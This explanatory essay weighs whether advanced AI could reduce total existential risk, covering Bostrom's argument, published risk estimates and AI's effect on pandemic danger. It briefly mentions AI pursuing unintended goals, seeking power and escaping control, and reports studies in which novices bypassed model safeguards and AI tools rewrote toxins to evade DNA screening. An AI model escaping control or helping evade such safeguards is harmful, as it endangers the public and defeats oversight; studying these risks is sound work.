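# Could advanced AI lower the total existential risk to future people, and would that justify its own risk?

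## What is the argument that AI could lower the total risk to future people?

Many researchers fear that very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Some of them also think it could protect humanity from other disasters, such as engineered plagues, nuclear war and weapons not yet invented. If it reduced those risks by more than it added, future people would be safer if it were built. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that there is no safe option, whether or not people build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Without it, he argues, 170,000 people a day will keep dying from disease, ageing and other misfortunes, and the danger of extinction seems likely to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Building it would create new dangers, above all that the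 AI pursues goals its makers never intended, but would also give humanity a chance to remove most of the old ones.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that slowly rises and accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk of death within a few hours, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison suits AI development better than Russian roulette, which other writers had used, because refusing surgery, unlike refusing to play roulette, leaves the patient in danger. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will accept and whether a better surgeon is likely to become available soon.

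*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half the world would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. *Background risk* is the existential risk that would remain if nobody built advanced AI, such as the chance that somebody releases a plague that kills everyone.

*State risk* accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids are the example given on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. If nobody learns to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. *Transition risk*, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. Here, it is the risk of building and deploying advanced AI. The patient's diseased heart is a state risk, and the operation is a transition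 risk.

An *imposed risk* is one that a party's action creates for others who have not agreed to it, as when a factory's fumes raise the neighbours' chance of cancer. *Non-consequentialist ethics* covers moral theories under which an act can be wrong even if it has the best expected outcome. For example, most people think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy visitor to supply organs for five dying patients, even though it would save more lives.

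### The argument in five steps

1. Background risk is substantial.
2. Advanced AI would reduce it.
3. The reduction is larger than the risk that AI itself adds.
4. No safer route gives as much protection.
5. An action that lowers everyone's total risk is permissible.

Therefore, building advanced AI is permissible.

Some invented figures show how the first three steps fit together. Suppose that background risk over some long period is 20%, that building advanced AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that if all goes well the AI cuts the remaining risk to 4%. Humanity then survives with probability 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%, so total risk falls from 20% to about 9%. If background risk were only 4% and the same AI cut it to 1%, total risk would rise from 4% to about 6%. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second there is less background risk for it to remove, which is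 why much of the dispute is about how large the various risks are.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. An operation can be far better than doing nothing and still be foolish if a pill would work as well. If vaccines, treaties or less powerful AI could remove most of the background risk, it would be a mistake to compare superintelligence only with having no superintelligence.

These four steps are factual claims, so someone who knew enough about how weapons, viruses, governments and machines behave could settle them without moral philosophy. They are hard to check, however, and all but the first concern a technology that does not yet exist in the relevant form.

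The last step is a moral principle, so no amount of evidence for the other four can establish it. Suppose a water company's chemists discover a mineral that would protect customers from a fatal infection but kill a smaller number of them. The chemists can show that fewer people will die if the company adds it, but that doesn't settle whether the company may add it without asking anybody. Someone who judges acts purely by expected outcomes will accept step 5, and will probably make the stronger claim that the company (or the AI developer) *ought* to go ahead. A non-consequentialist can grant every factual step and still hold that lowering one risk does not cancel the wrong of imposing another.

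Step 5 permits *netting*, which means subtracting the risk an action removes from the risk it creates and judging the action only by the result. Netting seems acceptable in the heart patient's case because he bears the risk, gets the benefit, and consents. With AI, a few companies and governments make the decision, but it endangers everyone else too.

### Who makes the argument, and in what form

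*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the core of the argument, which depends on whether superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology arrives first. Bostrom feared that people would use nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with nanotechnology, so humanity faces one major danger instead of two. He concluded that overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

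This early version assumes, as the five steps do not, that somebody will eventually build superintelligence if it is feasible. On that assumption, the world faces AI's own risk either way. The question is then when to take that risk, and a supporter no longer has to show that taking it is better than never building superintelligence. That case is easier to make, but it fails if the world could hold off indefinitely. There is also some tension within the conclusion, because great care takes time.

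In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out the distinction between state and step risks. He also proposed a general rule that technology policy should slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. Both halves of the rule apply to superintelligence, so using it to decide whether to slow superintelligence down or speed it up requires comparing how much risk superintelligence would add with how much it would reduce.

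Stephen McAleese tried to set up that comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. In his account, the total jumps when the first superintelligence arrives and then stops climbing, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned system (one whose goals fit human values) is powerful enough to prevent the rest. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but also exposes humanity to another year of the other risks. Delay therefore tends to lower the total if AI's risk is large relative to the sum of the others, and to raise it if AI's risk is relatively small. McAleese thinks the yearly risk from asteroids, or even nuclear war, is too low to be much reason to hurry. He thinks the best reason is other transition risks, from technologies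 such as synthetic biology that might one day let almost anyone cause a global catastrophe. That reason is narrower than the usual picture of AI as a general protector, and it makes step 1 depend heavily on future inventions.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023. In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02, a figure that has become better known than his reasons for it. The benefit he had in mind was knowledge, such as the true quantum theory of gravity or an explanation of consciousness. He did not know whether AI could also help with war, climate change and the other crises that worried him, which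 he treated as a separate question, and he wanted to see what happened when somebody tried.

Some readers took the 2% for an estimate of how dangerous AI is. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said that. Even before AI, he wrote, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at far more than 2%, from nuclear war, runaway climate change, ecological collapse or something else. He gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", that it would play a central role in saving humanity. On balance he favoured continuing AI research, with extreme caution.

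These few sentences contain the first three steps of the argument and show how small a margin it can rest on. If the two probabilities are equal, they cancel, and AI makes humanity no safer. The argument then depends on the "maybe". Aaronson acknowledged that any number he gave might rest on other made-up numbers. He also said that his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe had certainly not gone down with the rise of AI, given the volatility that AI might bring. That is awkward to believe alongside step 2, though one can believe that AI makes the world more dangerous on the way to making it safer.

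In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) conflates the two posts. He presents the 2% as the risk Aaronson would accept in the hope that AI will save people from other threats, but in the post that introduced the Faust parameter, Aaronson would accept the risk in exchange for answers. Häggström also warns that a developer who thinks 2% acceptable for one new model will presumably think it acceptable for the next, and so will the developer's competitors. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after thirty-five releases.

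Among the heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to making this argument. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He compared AI to the cavalry: "I think we need the cavalry today." He was referring to climate and disease, and he doubted that countries would cooperate on climate quickly enough without new technology. In a TIME profile, he also expected AI to dissolve conflicts over scarce resources, which is at least related to war.

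That loosely matches steps 1 and 2, though he was talking about pressing problems and did not say that any of them might end humanity. He was agnostic on step 3. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would tend to seek power and escape control, he answered that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk, so he cannot have subtracted it from the risks AI might reduce. His stated test is also different. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him on the need to get artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) "safely over the line" so that its benefits fully outweigh its risks. That test counts benefits of every kind, while the argument about total risk counts only the dangers AI would add or remove.

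Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes two essays by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines a century of scientific progress squeezed into a decade, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) goes through the ways AI could go terribly wrong while insisting on pressing ahead. At Davos in 2026, in a discussion broadcast on the World Economic Forum's podcast, an interviewer asked Amodei whether humanity would get through this period without destroying itself. He replied that people could address the risk if they worked together, and that racing ahead without guardrails could end badly. He was claiming that AI's own risk is manageable, and he did not say how much other risk AI would remove.

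Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the best-known public statement on AI extinction risk. In the text reprinted in The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024), the signatories ask the world to treat that risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They name AI as a threat but do not claim that it would reduce the others. Their signatures therefore don't show that the three men hold the full argument, though parts of it are clearly circulating at their companies.

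### A different argument, about medicine and wealth

Company leaders speak more often about what AI will do for health and prosperity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Hassabis predicted a "new golden era of discovery" within ten or fifteen years, with personalised treatments, cures for major diseases, and new materials that make fusion or better solar power possible. These benefits would be worth having even if there were no existential risk, but they do little to support step 3. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would spare millions of people great misery but barely change the chance of human extinction.

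Bostrom's 2026 calculations measure benefits to people alive now rather than reductions in risk to future people, although his introduction mentions avoiding war and countering new bioweapons. In his simplest model, the average living person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

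Almost all of that tolerance for risk comes from assuming that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If it extended the 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would drop to one in three. A launch can also be justified under the model even if it is very bad for future people. At a 90% chance of extinction, living people would still have an expected 140 years instead of 40, but future people would have a 90% chance of never being born.

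Bostrom adopts a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He explicitly leaves for future work the impersonal perspective, which also counts generations that may or may not come to exist and makes existential risk a central concern. He cites an earlier paper of his own showing that, on the impersonal view, very long delays can be worth it if they make extinction less likely. The 97% figure comes from the person-affecting calculation, so it doesn't show that a risk that high is worth running for the sake of future generations.

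Critics of the argument differ on which step they reject. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think creating it would almost certainly lead to doom, so for them the argument fails at step 3. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy made the comparison with Russian roulette in 2023, and Bostrom says the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made similar arguments. Häggström, who criticizes Bostrom's paper and Amodei's second essay together, objects to the size of the risk and to the fact that nobody has asked the rest of humanity for permission to take it.

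## How large are the risks being compared?

Building AI looked worthwhile with a background risk of 20% and a 5% risk from AI, but those figures were invented. Most published estimates make it look less worthwhile, at least for this century. These estimates also differ by factors of thousands, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

### Ord's estimates

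In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. He put natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and all other natural disasters together at the same figure. He added 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia. His total was 1 in 6. These are one well-informed person's judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

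In a talk in early 2024, he said that climate risk had gone down, because the worst emissions paths and the most extreme warming had come to look less likely. He said nuclear risk had gone up because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new estimates, since he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. In 2020 he had called the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book, but on the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) he called it "certainly less speculative now".

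The most generous test of step 3 is a perfect protector, an AI that either destroys humanity or, failing that, removes every other existential danger at once. No real system could do so well. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9%. Subtracting AI from his total instead leaves just under 7%, because he did not simply add the estimates together. Both figures are below the 10% he gives for AI, so on his numbers even the perfect protector would make the century slightly more dangerous than it would be without it. A supporter has to argue that AI is safer than Ord thought or that the other dangers are worse, or else count the safety of later centuries too, which is a different calculation.

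More than half of that 9% comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group. Nuclear war contributes 0.1 percentage points. If Ord is right, an AI that only abolished nuclear war would barely change the total, so the argument works only if AI reduces the risk from engineered plagues and unforeseen dangers.

### Natural risk

Only natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, have a long record. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that humanity's natural *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per year given survival so far, is below 1 in 870,000.

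The estimate rests partly on how long humans have survived. If the hazard rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−μ*T*). The genus *Homo*, which includes humans and their closest extinct relatives, goes back about two million years. A lineage would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long at a hazard rate of 1 in 870,000, but only about a two in a billion chance at 1 in 100,000. Survival this long would therefore be very unlikely at rates much above the bound. People can study this record only if their own ancestors survived, which could make the past look safer than it was. The estimate also draws on the typical survival of other mammal species and on the record of large natural catastrophes, which are less subject to this bias.

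The bound is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's figure. An AI that stopped every asteroid and eruption would therefore lower the risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per century, which adds very little to the argument. No similar bound exists for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and even with a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had about a 45% chance of surviving this long.

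### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that mostly resolve within two years. The rest were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

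According to the EA Forum summary of the results, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.004% from non-human causes. The risks other than AI add up to about 0.09%. On those figures, even if AI eliminated all the other risks, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be about four times as high with AI as without it.

But the organisers also asked for the total risk of extinction, and the superforecasters' median was 1%. Subtracting 0.38% for AI leaves 0.62%, which is more than the risk from AI, so on this estimate the perfect protector is worth having. About half of the total belongs to no named danger. Some of that half may reflect dangers the tournament did not ask about, and some probably arises because medians from separate questions need not add up. The pathogen figures also came from a separate, later survey.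 Whether the protector is worth having therefore depends on whether one trusts the superforecasters' total or their estimates for individual dangers.

Both the 0.38% estimate and Ord's 1 in 10 average over futures in which nobody builds advanced AI, but anyone deciding whether to build it needs to know the risk if it is built. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The question did not specify a cause, but the institute treats the answer as AI risk. On that reading, even a perfect protector would again add more risk than the 0.62% it removed.

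The experts were more pessimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gives a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. The median AI specialist gives a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which leaves 3 percentage points for everything else and makes the two risks equal. This comparison is rough because the two medians come from different groups of experts.

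### Extinction and mere catastrophe

The tournament also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as events that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times likelier than nuclear war to cause extinction, but they gave a 4% chance to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and only 2.13% to one from AI. Their total for catastrophe was about 9%. On these figures, the perfect protector would prevent about three times as much catastrophic risk as it causes.

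Most of the prevented disasters would have left billions of people alive, so that conclusion would be a mistake if the subject is existential risk. By the superforecasters' median estimates, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in 6. For future people, preventing one nuclear catastrophe would therefore not make up for causing one AI catastrophe, though both would be terrible for the people living through them.

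Some surveys count much smaller events as catastrophes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, those outcomes could include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The superforecasters' 2% for the whole century was the chance of a catastrophe that met the tournament's threshold of roughly 800 million deaths.

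### Newer estimates

The 2022 figures are out of date because they predate ChatGPT. That year the research group AI Impacts also surveyed AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines with human-level abilities would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The question covered the long run and had no end date.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every few months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 round, in which the experts considered two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the 10%-of-humanity threshold, at 2% in the slow future and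 10% in the rapid one.

These answers bear on step 2 as well. In the rapid future, the experts put catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow future, they attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7% and about 5% for other causes. If they expected powerful AI to prevent many pandemics and wars, the 5% should be noticeably smaller in the rapid future than in the slow one. Subtracting medians gives only rough estimates, and the round was about AI's harms, with the institute leaving its benefits for the next round. Still, the estimates don't support the argument, and the experts seem to have expected rapid progress to about double the total risk.

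AI systems now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, which in September 2026 was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause, about twice the LEAP experts' estimates. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones, which would include questions about the end of civilisation.

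| Who, and when | Method | What it counts | From AI | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One author's judgement | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament medians | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Tournament medians | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament medians | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 9% |
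| Experts, 2022 | Tournament medians | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 12% | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Survey median | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if human-level AI is built | 5% | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel medians | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Median of models | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

### Counting the same plague twice

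If terrorists used an advanced AI to design a plague that killed everyone, it would be both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, and a careless list of risks would include it under both. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters named pathogens and nuclear war among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Any who also included AI-made plagues in their answers to the pandemic question counted them twice.

How AI-assisted plagues are classified affects the comparison between the risk AI adds and the risk it could remove. Suppose, using invented figures, that over a century AI acting alone carries a 3% risk, plagues that people could make without AI carry 2%, and plagues they could make only with its help carry 1%. The total is about 6%. If the last 1% is counted under both AI and pandemics, AI appears to carry 4% and pandemics 3%, so the total is a point too high. The comparison is distorted more. Building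 AI would seem to add 4% but remove up to 3% by ending pandemics, when it could actually remove at most 2%, because the last 1% would not exist without AI. Counting AI-assisted plagues only under pandemics skews the comparison even further in AI's favor, since AI then seems to add 3% and remove up to 3%.

The solution is to count any risk that only AI makes possible as AI risk, not background risk. Published estimates seldom do this. Ord and the tournament's forecasters estimated pandemic risk for the actual world, which may well contain advanced AI, so subtracting their figures for AI risk from their totals gives only a rough idea of background risk. The LEAP experts disagreed about whether AI risk and background risk can be separated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who attributed a large share of the total to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every danger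 that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Even forecasters answering the same question with the same background material disagree enormously. In the tournament's raw data, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to the EA Forum, the worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

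The wording of the question also affects people's estimates, at least among the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Experts' views are probably firmer, but nobody knows by how much. The experts were also an unusual group, and because they volunteered to spend months discussing extinction, they may be more inclined than their colleagues to expect it. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that half of the experts dropped out before the end.

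Superforecasters also expected slower progress in AI than the experts did. Asked whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, they gave 1% and the experts 9%. But that does not explain most of the gap in their estimates of AI risk, which remained when the follow-up survey told both groups to assume AGI by 2070. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was then 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. The superforecasters also underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve, while experts had given 24.6%. That is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that depended on slow progress. It doesn't show that the high estimates are right, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38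 questions with known answers, and accuracy on those questions had no correlation with views about long-run risk.

Some critics think Ord's estimates are far too high for pandemics as well as AI. They argue that a plague would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to bring humanity below a viable population of about 7,000. Ebola, among the deadliest diseases known, kills up to about 90% of those it infects, and a successful quarantine in a single country would probably be enough to prevent extinction. In the EA Forum comparison, one sceptic, Fodor, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, a twenty-thousandth of Ord's figure.

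Whether a low estimate of AI risk supports the argument depends on the reasons behind it. Some tournament forecasters gave AI a low risk because they doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Somebody who thinks AI will be too weak to destroy humanity can hardly expect it to end war and disease. Forecasters who worried less about AI also tended to worry less about pathogens and nuclear weapons, so they saw less background risk for AI to remove.

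People who work on AI safety or run AI companies are at the other extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, without giving a number. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment from any cause before 2100. People who did not believe in such dangers would have been unlikely to attend.

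If AI's own risk is 25%, even the perfect protector would be worth having only if background risk exceeded 25%, and no published estimate of the other dangers in the table comes close to that. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain, so on their view no background risk could be high enough. Harford suspects that such numbers are made up. He may be right, but step 3 compares the sizes of two risks, so anyone who discards the numbers needs some other reason to believe that AI's risk is smaller.

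## Does AI make pandemics more or less dangerous?

Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are the largest named danger apart from AI, so an AI that helped protect against them could do a great deal of good. AI could also make them worse, because the knowledge used to design a vaccine can also help someone design the disease.

### From the first infection to the last dose

A pandemic can begin when a virus passes from animals to people, but one could also begin with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences, giving them a chance to stop a plague before anyone makes it. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, several of them from DNA suppliers and screening companies, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that the checking software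 missed them. They warned the suppliers before publishing, and the repaired software caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences most likely to work. But better software doesn't help if a supplier never checks its orders, and the physician Céline Gounder points to gaps in the rules on DNA screening (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and airline data for signs of outbreaks, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts, had reported it a day earlier. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, so the world lost more time to official delay than any software could have saved.

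AI may help more with outbreaks that no doctor has seen yet. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or airport air. Software could search the results for an unfamiliar sequence that keeps doubling, which would be a warning even before patients had symptoms. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), counts such surveillance among the things AI is changing, but somebody has to pay to collect the samples. Forecasting is further along. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke published PandemicLLM, which predicts trends in hospital admissions one to three weeks ahead. They tested it on past Covid data, and it helps hospitals prepare for outbreaks that have already been detected.

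AI has achieved the most in design. In mid-2025 Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies from scratch for 52 targets. Its scientists made at most 20 designs per target, and for half of the targets at least one design bound. At Stanford, Kyle Swanson and colleagues had a team of AI agents design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the Covid virus. Two of them bound better to recent variants. Binding to a target in a laboratory is only an early step towards protecting a patient, and most candidate drugs fail during development. Vaccine design by computer has gone further. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine built on a protein particle that University of Washington scientists had designed this way, before the current generation of AI.

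Design took up very little of the time needed to develop the Covid vaccines. Moderna settled on its design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after publication. An AI that instantly designed a perfect vaccine would have saved only about two of those days. But Covid was an easy case for design, because scientists had studied related viruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target. HIV still has no vaccine, although scientists have known about it since the 1980s. Faster design might save years if a pathogen were unfamiliar or had been deliberately made hard to vaccinate against.

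Most of the 326 days went on testing. Companies had to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers and then wait for enough of them to catch the virus. AI can help choose trial sites and analyse results, but it can't make an immune system respond sooner. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Its plan relies heavily on advance work, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial networks and factories ready. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting the goal during Covid would have saved more than eight million lives, or about 11 million if manufacturing and health systems had also been better.

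Even 100 days could be too long for the worst plagues. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, 1,000 infections would become a billion in that time. Somebody also has to make and deliver the doses. In January 2022, more than a year after the first authorisation, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Export limits, contracts and money explain much of that. An AI-designed vaccine that needed no freezer would help, but it would still need a factory and someone willing to share the doses.

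### How much do models help an attacker?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can provide a lot of information about biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on hard problems at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with access to leading 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices could have got more help from them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite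 the models' safeguards.

Novices did much worse in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices. They attempted, without a teacher, tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use leading models with their biological safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

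The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models seem to have been much better at helping people get started than at helping them rescue an experiment that was going wrong.

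Hardly anyone predicted this result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists before the results were out. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, but only 5% did. The virologists guessed 40%, the least accurate forecast of any group, perhaps because experts forget how hard their own skills were to learn.

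These results help interpret an earlier, more alarming forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that before 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it.

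The specialists also thought that safeguards could reverse most of this increase in risk. If governments made DNA suppliers screen their orders, and developers kept the most capable models closed and their protections hard to bypass, the median estimate fell to 0.4% a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the original rate, 14% with capable models and no new safeguards, and 4% with both measures.

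After seeing the results of the laboratory trial, the people in Parry and colleagues' survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. But they expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat, and 11% by 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so the 2030 figure may be too low, particularly if novices no longer need to do the work by hand. *Risky Business*, by the security nonprofit NTI, describes laboratories that customers can use remotely and where machines do much of the handling. NTI thinks these laboratories may allow fully automated, AI-driven research within a decade.

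All these forecasts concern outbreaks far smaller than an existential catastrophe. A hundred thousand deaths is about one in every 80,000 people, and Covid killed many times more. A novice who copied a known virus could cause terrible harm without coming close to ending humanity. Existential risk depends much more on whether AI can help skilled people make a pathogen worse than any that has evolved naturally.

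### What developers have found, and what they restrict

Anthropic tests its models for those two dangers separately. A model crosses the first threshold if it can seriously help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to make new weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed the first threshold. In a September 2026 assessment, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the second.

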